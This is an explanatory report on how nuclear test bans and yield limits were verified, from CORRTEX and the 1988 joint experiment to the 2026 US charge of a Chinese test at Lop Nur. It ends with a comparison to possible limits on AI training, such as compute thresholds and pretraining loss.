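The administration wanted to use another method, CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens, and analysts work out the yield from the speed of the shock.

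The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. That accuracy depended on knowing the rock and the position of the cable very well. At around 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the device and the crushed end of the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, estimates ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons, depending on which few milliseconds of the recording analysts used.

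Congress's technical advisers concluded in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods, which work from a distance. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A Norwegian station had recorded Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, from four of them. The yields estimated from those recordings were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields, though four explosions is a small sample.

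Ringdal (1989) found that ordinary P-wave magnitudes for the same four explosions scattered far more. Two of the explosions, in different parts of one Soviet testing area, had magnitudes that differed by 0.13 units relative to their yields. That difference would shift a yield estimate by nearly half, so even a single test site may need more than one calibration.

CORRTEX also cannot detect secret tests, because the tester has to let foreigners drill a hole beforehand. A former Pentagon official said in 1988 that some colleagues saw this as an advantage, because the longer the two governments discussed a method that could not verify a complete ban, the easier it would be to put off demands for one.

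### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 each country invited the other to measure one of its nuclear explosions. The Soviet team went to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and the American team went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September.

CORRTEX, the method the United States preferred, put the yield of the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons. By that measure, the United States had broken the treaty. The American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said the yield was clearly below the limit. According to TASS, the Soviet news agency, distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140 kilotons, exactly as planned.

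Both governments were satisfied. Each had now measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in June 1988 they had exchanged the calibration data promised in 1974, with the Soviet Union supplying yields for five past tests. In February 1990, President George H. W. Bush's first report on Soviet compliance dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

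The Senate Intelligence Committee records that Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed new verification rules on 1 June 1990. Each country had to announce its tests in advance. The other country could send inspectors to any test above 35 kilotons and use CORRTEX on any above 50. For selected tests, it could also record data at three seismic stations inside the testing country. The US stations were in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington state. In September the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none, after two earlier failures to complete ratification.

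The two countries made little use of the rules. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. American teams never monitored a Soviet test under the new rules, because the last one took place in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty came into force.

Once analysts knew how much the geology affected their estimates of yield, the high ones no longer looked like evidence of cheating. But calibration did not prove that every Soviet test had been legal. Ifft wrote long afterwards that, as far as he was aware, nobody outside Russia knew whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded 150 kilotons, and that the United States might also have done so by accident.

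Gorbachev made the calibration possible by agreeing to admit foreign teams, partly because he wanted agreements on missiles and on armies in Europe. Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was never the main obstacle to stricter limits, and that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing. The objections disappeared quickly, which gives their argument some support. But by then the administration also had far better data and the right to send inspectors, so its change of mind could have been sincere.

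### The charge against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of nuclear testing at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. Earlier US reports had raised only "concerns". DiNanno said that China had also prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, and that it had hidden its explosions from other countries by decoupling, which muffles them.

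Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, 720 kilometres away. Yeaw said there was very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion. He called it a "yield-producing" nuclear test but would not estimate its size or say whether the United States had any evidence besides the public seismic data, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). It may well have some that it is keeping secret, as governments often do to protect the source.

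China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Donald Trump had announced a plan to resume testing the previous October, and DiNanno mentioned it just before he turned to China. This is a reason to examine the American evidence closely, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong.

The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February it said the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC, which were too weak for it to assess their cause with confidence. Their estimated positions are about 59 kilometres apart. Locations for such faint events are rough, so the distance may mean little, but it does not fit well with the single explosion Yeaw alleged.

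NORSAR, the Norwegian observatory, also found a small signal from the region. Its P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as expected from an explosion. But an earthquake can look like this too, especially when seismologists have good data from only one station, because the strength of each kind of wave depends on the direction it leaves the fault. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test.

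Satellite images did not help much. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez, two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared pictures of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They note that the test could have taken place elsewhere at the site, or in one of those tunnels without leaving a trace on the surface. They also searched public earthquake catalogues and found only a magnitude 4.1 event on the evening of the alleged test, about 200 kilometres away and ten kilometres deep.

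Kitov searched the international network's recordings again, using 76 past events as templates to find weaker ones. The search found 30 events in a wide area around Lop Nur between 21 and 23 June 2020, including 12 on the day of the alleged test, though no analyst had checked the computer's list. The official bulletin had listed only one event, which was evidently the same distant one that Rodgers and Bermudez found. Twenty of the 30 occurred within the same nine hours of the day, and many were at places with a history of activity, so Kitov thinks most came from mining and other industry.

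These results show that small tremors are common in the region, though they don't refute the American charge. The alleged test also took place during the busy hours, so its timing doesn't distinguish it from a mining blast.

Seismologists have more success with larger events near Lop Nur. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to the test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of China's past nuclear tests. A magnitude 4.8 event makes waves about a hundred times as large as a magnitude 2.75 event does, which lets many more stations record it clearly.

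### Decoupling

In a decoupled test, the device explodes inside a large cavity rather than in close contact with the rock. The hot gas has room to expand, so it puts much less pressure on the walls. If the pressure is low enough, the walls flex and spring back instead of breaking, and much less of the explosion's energy becomes seismic waves.

The United States tried decoupling with a small nuclear explosion in a salt dome in Mississippi. The Soviet Union also carried out a decoupled test in salt, at Azgir in Kazakhstan, and Kitov writes that seismic stations outside the country did not detect it.

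How well this works depends on the rock. Liang summarises a 2012 National Academies report that found the best result on record, in salt, had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. Kitov cites experiments in which long, tunnel-like cavities reduced the seismic signals of chemical explosions by a factor of about five to ten.

Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur well suited to decoupling because it is a salt lake. But a tester needs a thick salt deposit deep underground, so salt on the surface doesn't help, and Liang reports that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock. The lower range therefore seems more likely.

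Decoupling is also risky for a country that tries it. The Academies noted that the tester would not know in advance exactly how much the cavity would muffle the explosion. Kitov warns that even if seismic stations miss a test in hard rock, escaping radioactive gas can expose it.

### What a magnitude of 2.75 could mean

For a fully coupled explosion, the Semipalatinsk formula gives a yield of 10^((2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75) = 0.0054 kilotons, or about five tonnes of TNT. If China muffled the explosion in rock by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been about 110 to 220 tonnes.

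Ben Dando of NORSAR gave Brumfiel a higher estimate, perhaps tens of tons if the explosion was coupled and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if it was decoupled. Much of the difference comes from the choice of formula. The formula fitted to North Korea's tests gives about 29 tonnes for a coupled explosion of the same magnitude. All these formulas are based on much larger explosions, so it is hard to know which works best for such a small one.

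| How the device was placed | Reduction in apparent yield | Yield by the Semipalatinsk formula | Yield by the North Korean formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock | None | 5 t | 29 t |
| In a tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 times | 27–54 t | 150–290 t |
| In a large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 times | 110–220 t | 590–1,200 t |
| In a large cavity in salt | 70 times | 380 t | 2,100 t |

If the event was nuclear, a reasonable guess for its yield is one or two hundred tonnes, but the yield could have been several times larger or smaller.

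Tests of this size are useful for some purposes. According to the National Academies' 2012 report, explosions below 100 tons could help a country check weapon safety and develop simple low-yield bombs. With explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton, the country could also improve some warhead designs and prove that a compact weapon works.

Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, argues that small secret tests could matter a great deal. Modern weapons usually contain a little fusion gas that boosts the first stage of the explosion, and he cites a report that tests of up to 500 tons would let designers study how this gas ignites. He also quotes Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, who said that most new designs could be adequately tested at one to ten kilotons. By that standard, a test of one or two hundred tons would be too small to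 test most of them adequately.

China might benefit more from testing than the United States would, because it has carried out only 45 tests. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, suggests that China might want lower-yield weapons for a limited war. Rodgers and Bermudez also raise the possibility of an accident. In 1957, an American safety test unexpectedly released energy equal to 500 tons of TNT, and workers had to leave a large part of the test site.

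### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel in Nevada to study how to detect decoupled tests. The NNSA (2026), which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, said researchers measured ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals. They had also added radioactive tracers, whose movement can show how gas would leak from a real test. The data will go into the models American analysts use to recognise small nuclear explosions.

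The NNSA's announcement said the United States had "determined" that the alleged Chinese test took place. China had already called the charge "entirely unfounded", according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

American analysts will probably get better at recognising decoupled explosions in general. But the experiment measured how waves and gas move through rock in Nevada, and the dispute is about an event in western China. The United States overestimated Soviet yields in the 1970s because it relied on Nevada's geology.

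### Why calibration worked for one dispute and not the other

In the 1980s nobody doubted that the Soviet Union had carried out the tests. Stations all over the world recorded them, since a 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk makes seismic waves about 2,000 times as large as those from a magnitude 2.75 event. The only question was how large the tests were, and one error in the formula for calculating yield from seismic waves affected every estimate. Once scientists knew the yields of a few explosions, they could correct the estimates for the rest.

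The Lop Nur dispute is over whether there was a nuclear explosion at all. Only one test is alleged, and NORSAR had only one good station for studying it. A better formula could be used to estimate the size of a magnitude 2.75 explosion, but not to show that the event was an explosion, let alone a nuclear one.

An inspection soon afterwards might have settled it. By the time DiNanno made the charge, more than five years had passed, and any argon-37 had gone through nearly 60 half-lives. Longer-lived debris would still be in the cavity, but inspectors would first have to find the cavity. The CTBTO's two estimated positions are too far apart to fit in a single 50-kilometre inspection area. In any case, the CTBT's inspection rules are not yet in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty.

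American and Chinese scientists also have less freedom to work together than Cochran and Velikhov had in 1986. In July 2026 Landay reported for Reuters that China had been holding Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American seismologist, since November 2024 on an espionage charge. Chen had studied North Korea's nuclear tests with American government funding and Chinese co-authors, using public data. His wife says Chinese officials have questioned him about this work more than a hundred times. An adviser to the family believes China wants to learn how to hide its own tests, but has offered no direct evidence.

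Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the United States, Russia and China visit one another's test sites. As a fallback, they suggest allowing tests below about 500 tons under open monitoring. The three countries would then need to agree on how to measure yields near a limit, which was also a problem under the TTBT.

Site visits could reveal more if China also allowed a chemical explosion of known size at Lop Nur. Seismologists could compare the Kazakhstan station's recording of it with the one from June 2020. A close match would suggest that the earlier event was an explosion in roughly the same place, and a poor match would weaken the American case. To show whether the 2020 event was nuclear, somebody would still have to find the cavity and drill into it.

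## Why has testing almost stopped under a treaty that is not in force?

North Korea is the only state that has openly carried out a nuclear test explosion this century, although the CTBT has never come into force. The first five nuclear powers had stopped testing by the time the treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Since then, each has judged that it would lose more than it would gain by being the first to resume. That judgment depends partly on what governments believe their rivals are doing, so American accusations of secret testing have put the halt at risk.

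### How five countries stopped

The Soviet Union stopped first, carrying out its last test in October 1990 and declaring a one-year moratorium a year later. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) gives much of the credit to a protest movement in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out 468 of its 715 tests. The movement got Moscow to close the Semipalatinsk site. The Soviet state was also short of money and falling apart, so it is hard to say what the protests would have achieved on their own.

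In the United States, Congress halted testing against the president's wishes. Campaigners persuaded members of both parties to answer the Soviet moratorium with a law, which passed as part of a larger spending bill. President George H. W. Bush signed it in October 1992 and vowed to get it repealed the next year, but he lost the election a month later. The law stopped tests for nine months and then allowed a small number, mainly for safety, until 1996. Engineers abandoned a nearly ready American and British test called Icecap and left its tower standing in the Nevada desert. Britain had tested only in Nevada since 1962, so the American law ended British testing too.

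The American moratorium on testing was due to expire in mid-1993. Graham (2021), in *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium*, recalls that he had a vote on extending it only because everyone senior to him at the government's arms control agency had left. He was the agency's general counsel and automatically became acting director the day President Bill Clinton took office. Clinton extended the moratorium that July on condition that no other country tested. China tested in October, but Clinton extended it again. The United States was evidently willing to refrain from testing even when another country tested, at least when that country was so far behind.

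France and China finished the tests they wanted before they stopped. President François Mitterrand had suspended French tests in 1992, but in June 1995 his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced eight more to confirm the design of a new submarine warhead and collect data for computer models. Protests and boycotts followed, and the UN General Assembly voted 85 to 18 for a resolution deploring current tests. Chirac ended the series in January 1996, after six tests.

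China carried out seven tests after the United States stopped, according to the chronology in Medalia (2006), *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban*. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of nuclear weapons, explains in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* (2025) that China kept testing because its existing warheads were too big and heavy for the road-mobile missile it was building, and its designers needed time to perfect a smaller one. In June 1996 China announced that it would test once more and then stop, and it carried out that final test on 29 July.

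The two countries that chose their own stopping date waited until after the tests they most wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped under pressure at home instead, but by then they had carried out 85% of all nuclear tests in history.

### Agreeing on zero

Formal talks on the treaty began in Geneva in January 1994, and the negotiators soon had to decide whether to allow very small tests. American laboratories wanted to keep hydronuclear tests, which start a chain reaction but release very little energy, and some other countries wanted a much higher limit. On 4 August 1995 the US Senate voted 56 to 44 to keep $50 million for hydronuclear tests. France accepted a ban on tests of any yield on 10 August, and Clinton decided to seek one the next day. Russia formally endorsed such a ban in April 1996.

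Zero was probably the easiest limit to agree on, because any higher limit would have suited some laboratories better than others. Clinton paired it with six "safeguards" meant to keep the arsenal reliable, much as Kennedy had promised his military chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests in 1963.

Countries without nuclear weapons also had some leverage, because in May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely, and at the same conference the nuclear powers committed to finish negotiating a test ban by the end of 1996.

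India objected that the draft let the five established powers keep their weapons, and in June 1996 it refused to sign unless they set a timetable for giving them up. The Geneva conference works by consensus, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) explains, so India was able to block the text in August. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

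### The list of 44

The treaty comes into force only after 44 named countries have ratified it. All of them had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. Russia, China and Britain insisted on a strict rule because they didn't want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test.

This gives every country on the list a veto. If each of the 44 independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10% (0.95^44).

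By August 2016, 36 of the 44 countries whose ratification is required had ratified the treaty, according to FAS's *Update on Comprehensive Test Ban, & More from CRS* (2016). Russia has since withdrawn its ratification, which leaves 35. Of the other eight countries that have not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed. Tonga's recent ratification completed the Pacific region, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026), but it brought the treaty no closer to taking effect because Tonga is not one of the 44.

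Several of the holdouts are waiting for one another. Egypt's foreign minister said in 2005 that his country would not ratify until Israel joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan has tied its position to India's, and most observers expect China to wait for the United States.

The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds it needed. The treaty's supporters had helped to bring about the vote. In July all 45 Democratic senators wrote to Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the foreign relations committee, demanding hearings. He refused, but at the end of September the Republican leader suddenly offered ten hours of debate and a vote. Clinton saw that he would lose and, two days before the vote, asked unsuccessfully for a delay.

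Opponents said that the United States had not yet shown it could maintain its warheads without tests, and that the monitoring network was unfinished. Both objections were fair in 1999 and are much weaker now, but no president has sent the treaty back for a vote.

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Vladimir Putin said he was matching the American position. Russia remains a signatory, and its monitoring stations kept sending data.

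Signing a treaty carries some legal weight, because a country that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. In September 2016 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France said that any nuclear test explosion would defeat the purpose of the CTBT. The UN Security Council took note of their statement in a resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

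A signatory can escape the duty by making clear that it doesn't intend to join. The first Trump administration came close in 2018, when it announced that it would not seek ratification. But the United States has never withdrawn its signature, and in 2026 it accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory, so it presumably thinks the duty still applies.

### Why the halt has lasted

The main nuclear powers may already have learned enough from testing. Kulacki argues that designers learn less from each further test, so American and Russian designers might not learn much from another. In 2002 he heard a scientist from China's testing programme tell colleagues in Beijing that the two superpowers wanted the ban to preserve their lead.

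This explains American and Russian restraint well, but not India's. India announced five nuclear explosions on two days in May 1998. One device was supposed to be a hydrogen bomb, but in 2009 a senior scientist from the project said its yield had fallen well short of what was intended. The Indian government disagrees. Such doubt about its most powerful weapon gives India a good technical reason to test again, yet it has not done so in 28 years. Pakistan responded with six announced explosions later the same month and hasn't tested since either.

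Substitutes for testing have also reduced the need for it. In subcritical experiments, X-ray machines and other instruments record how plutonium behaves when shocked. Scientists feed the results into computer models of a whole warhead and check the models against records of old tests. The United States carried out its first experiment in this programme in July 1997 and its 23rd in August 2006, and Russia announced seven between September 1999 and January 2000. In December 1998 the American energy and defence secretaries reported that the stockpile had no problems that required underground testing.

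The American programme of subcritical experiments began almost five years after the last American test, so it can't explain why the United States stopped testing, but it helps explain why the laboratories have not pressed harder to resume. The models are also most useful to countries with many old tests to check them against, which again favours the United States and Russia.

The risk of detection deters secret tests more than open ones. A government developing a new hydrogen bomb in secret would need several explosions of many kilotons, which the monitoring network would very probably record. But detection deters only governments that care about the consequences. North Korea announced its tests and wanted the world to notice them.

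The United States and other countries imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests, and the five established nuclear powers jointly condemned the tests. The United States lifted most of its sanctions within a few years. By then, India and Pakistan had declared their own moratoria on testing, which they reaffirmed together in 2004.

The treaty may even have encouraged India to test. It required India's ratification to enter into force, even though India had already said it would not sign, and it provided for a conference in 1999 on how to speed up ratification. Many Indian officials thought they would soon lose their chance to test.

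The largest powers' best reason not to test first is probably that their rivals would test too. Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* describes the moratoria as informal and unilateral but reciprocal. If the United States tested, Russia and China would probably follow, and China has the most to learn from testing. Experts interviewed in Losey (2025), *Experts*, also said that a US test would give other countries a chance to catch up. But if China started a new round of tests itself, it would take most of the blame and free the United States to test as well.

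North Korea had much less to lose. It had not signed the treaty, had few allies to offend, and needed tests to show that it had a working weapon. It declared a halt in 2018, after six tests. It later said it no longer felt bound by the halt, but it has not tested again. Perhaps its designers learned what they needed from the large explosion of 2017, or perhaps China warned it against another test.

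### What ending tests did and did not limit

The test ban mainly limits new warhead designs. The National Academies concluded in 2012 that even experienced nuclear powers were unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of designs they had already tested, unless they carried out several tests of more than a kiloton. The barrier is higher for a beginner. A simple fission bomb may work without a prior test, as the Hiroshima design did, but a warhead light enough for a long-range missile usually requires designs boosted with fusion gas and then two-stage hydrogen bombs. A beginner would have little confidence in either without tests.

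North Korea's record fits this. It needed six tests over eleven years to get from about one kiloton to a couple of hundred.

A test ban may be becoming less of an obstacle to new weapon designs. Kulacki thinks the United States and China may now be able to develop reliable ones without explosions. People outside the laboratories can't easily judge this, and even the designers might not be sure until they tried.

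Countries have also kept rebuilding and modifying their existing weapons, which the ban allows. In September 2026 the United States finished making the sealed assemblies that hold the second, hydrogen-bomb stage of the B61-13, a new version of a bomb that dates from the 1960s. It finished seven months ahead of schedule, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA Completes B61-13 Canned Subassembly Production at Y-12* (2026). In November the United States announced that it could again produce a specialised weapons material after a gap of 20 years, as described in the department's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026).

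A test ban also doesn't limit how many weapons a country builds. China had a little over 200 as late as 2019 and is on course for 1,000 deployed weapons by 2030, according to American intelligence estimates in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). Its last open test was in 1996. In its final tests, China perfected the compact warhead it needed for the mobile missiles that still form the core of its force, so it could still expand its arsenal after it stopped testing. World stockpiles have fallen to around 12,000 warheads since their peak in the 1980s because Washington and Moscow retired old weapons after the Cold War, partly under separate treaties. The last of those treaties expired in February 2026.

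The ban's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is harder to measure. North Korea is the only new nuclear power since 1998, but most countries without the bomb had already promised not to build one. A test ban also can't stop a determined government from making a simple weapon in secret. South Africa built six in the 1980s without a confirmed test. But under the ban, a country can no longer prove openly that its bomb works, as India did in 1974, without becoming an outcast.

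### Trump's instruction and Putin's reply

On 30 October 2025, hours before he met Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump posted an instruction to the Department of War to test "on an equal basis". Nobody was sure what he meant. Some people thought he was talking about missiles, because the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, carries out American nuclear tests, as Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*.

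In an interview recorded the next day, Trump said that Russia and China were testing without talking about it and that the United States would test too. Two days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the planned tests as "non-critical", which would mean no nuclear explosion. Meanwhile, the United States for the first time cast the only vote against the UN's annual resolution supporting the test ban.

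Putin replied on 5 November by telling his ministries to draw up proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests. He said Russia would respond in kind if the United States or another signatory tested. One would expect this if the moratoria rest on reciprocity. Each government said it would only be following the other, and each could cite the other's statements as a reason to prepare.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said that by the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, on 10 September 2026, the United States had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, but he believed the White House was still exploring the option. Two weeks later, the Russian foreign ministry said it was especially alarmed by American statements about starting preparations to test, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям*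 (2026). Russia has an interest in blaming the United States, and an instruction to prepare would still be a long way from a test. A 2003 American law set a target of being ready to test within 18 months of a decision.

On 9 October, Kimball told a meeting at the UN that no state was openly violating the treaty, and no nuclear test explosion was reported in November. By then the world had gone more than nine years without a confirmed test, the longest gap since 1945.

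### The dispute over zero yield

The meaning of Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" depends on what Russia and China are doing. The United States has long suspected both of running experiments that start a small chain reaction. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, told NPR that the two countries may think the treaty allows these experiments, because it doesn't define an explosion.

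Russia has publicly accepted the stricter reading. In 2017 its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, and the head of the CTBTO wrote that the treaty bans nuclear explosions "whatever the yield". If Russia has carried out such experiments since, it has broken a rule it had accepted.

The rule depends on *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and the total number of splits is the starting number multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.9, a thousand initial splits lead to ten thousand in all, but with *k* = 1.1, the hundredth generation or so is nearly 14,000 times as large as the first.

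So permitted and banned experiments differ clearly in their physics. But a banned hydronuclear test may release less energy than the ordinary explosives that set it off, and a seismometer in another country could not distinguish it from a permitted experiment. This makes zero the hardest limit to check from a distance, even though it was easy to agree on.

False alarms are also possible. In August 1997 American officials told a newspaper that Russia might have set off a nuclear explosion, and in November the US government formally dropped the claim.

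Measuring radiation near the experiment could settle the matter. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. Arms control groups had proposed similar measures in 2005, but some governments called the idea premature.

The idea has a better chance now than it did then, though perhaps not a good one. The Trump administration has been quietly talking with Beijing about China's arsenal and compliance with the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The two sides have discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that Washington is pushing for the visits,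 and CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a CNN source who said China first raised them.

The visits under discussion include American national laboratories and similar Chinese facilities, but a laboratory tour would not reveal what happens in the tunnels at Lop Nur. China has also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site, according to an American official quoted in *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

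## What in AI development could be limited as nuclear tests were?

Nothing in AI development is as easy to limit as a nuclear explosion. A large training run comes closest, because it is expensive and developers still depend on it. But seismometers can't detect a training run as they can a nuclear test, and developers get more out of the same amount of computing every year. People who want to slow AI down have therefore also proposed limits on how well a model predicts text, how companies divide up their computing power, and what finished models can do.

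### Why tests were a good thing to limit

A nuclear test is a distinct event that happens in one place and takes less than a second. It also has a clear physical threshold, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. Negotiators could therefore ban tests without defining weapons research, a nearly hopeless task because much of that research looks like ordinary physics.

New weapon designs, above all compact hydrogen warheads, also largely depended on tests. All but the smallest tests send signals across borders. Nuclear explosions have few civilian uses, and only about 3% of American detonations explored them, so banning peaceful explosions as well as weapons tests sacrificed little.

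It also helped that the unit of measurement stayed the same. The TTBT's 150-kiloton limit refers to an amount of energy, and a kiloton was the same in 1990 as in 1974. A stable unit may be the hardest property to match for AI.

### Training compute

Laws already use training compute to sort models. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26. Neither law caps training, but the same measure could be used to set a cap. A draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, relies on compute thresholds.

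Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the compute. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data, each number in the model (a parameter) takes part in about six operations, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the Californian threshold. An auditor can check this figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of their capacity the run used.

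The count is fairly objective, but the level of capability it corresponds to changes quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute. The table shows how this would affect a cap fixed at 10^26 if the rate stayed the same.

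| Years after the cap begins | What a run at the cap does, relative to the start | Cap needed to hold capability constant | Chips for a run that first needed 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 6 times as much | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 36 times as much | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 |
| 3 | 216 times as much | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 |

Governments could lower the cap every year, but the last column shows that a training run that once filled a data centre would fit into a server room three years later. Far more people could then carry it out unnoticed. A strict cap might slow the efficiency gains, since researchers find many of them through large experiments, but it probably would not stop them.

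A cap of 10^26 operations would already miss much of the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each, and many took far fewer. Some of those models advanced the frontier.

Another weakness is that the laws were written around pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and capability no longer comes mainly from that stage. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and the software strengthens whatever led to good answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that most planned laws assumed more pretraining would lead to better AI, at a time when companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer.

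Reinforcement learning is a slow way to learn because the model may get only a single verdict after a long attempt, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every token. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), this cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Even so, a small amount of reinforcement learning taught the first reasoning models to make good use of much longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times as long in one example, while adding only about 1% to the cost of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when these models appeared.

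Legislators can count the computation used for reinforcement learning towards a threshold, as SB 53 does. Computation at the time of use is much harder to include, because the developer has already finished training and customers decide how long the model reasons. A model below the threshold can also perform like one above it if someone pays for enough reasoning.

### Pretraining loss and the proposal for common limits

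A limit on results would not need updating whenever developers found a more efficient way to achieve them. One such result is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, the loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over the whole text, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

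*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%.

The figures come from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who published them in November 2026 although competitors could learn from them where his company stood. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI mostly draws on a single process, training a program to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge body of text. On this view, a model that predicts better is more intelligent, regardless of which methods produced it or whether people or AI systems discovered them.

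He concluded that developers should agree on common limits, using loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that he expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

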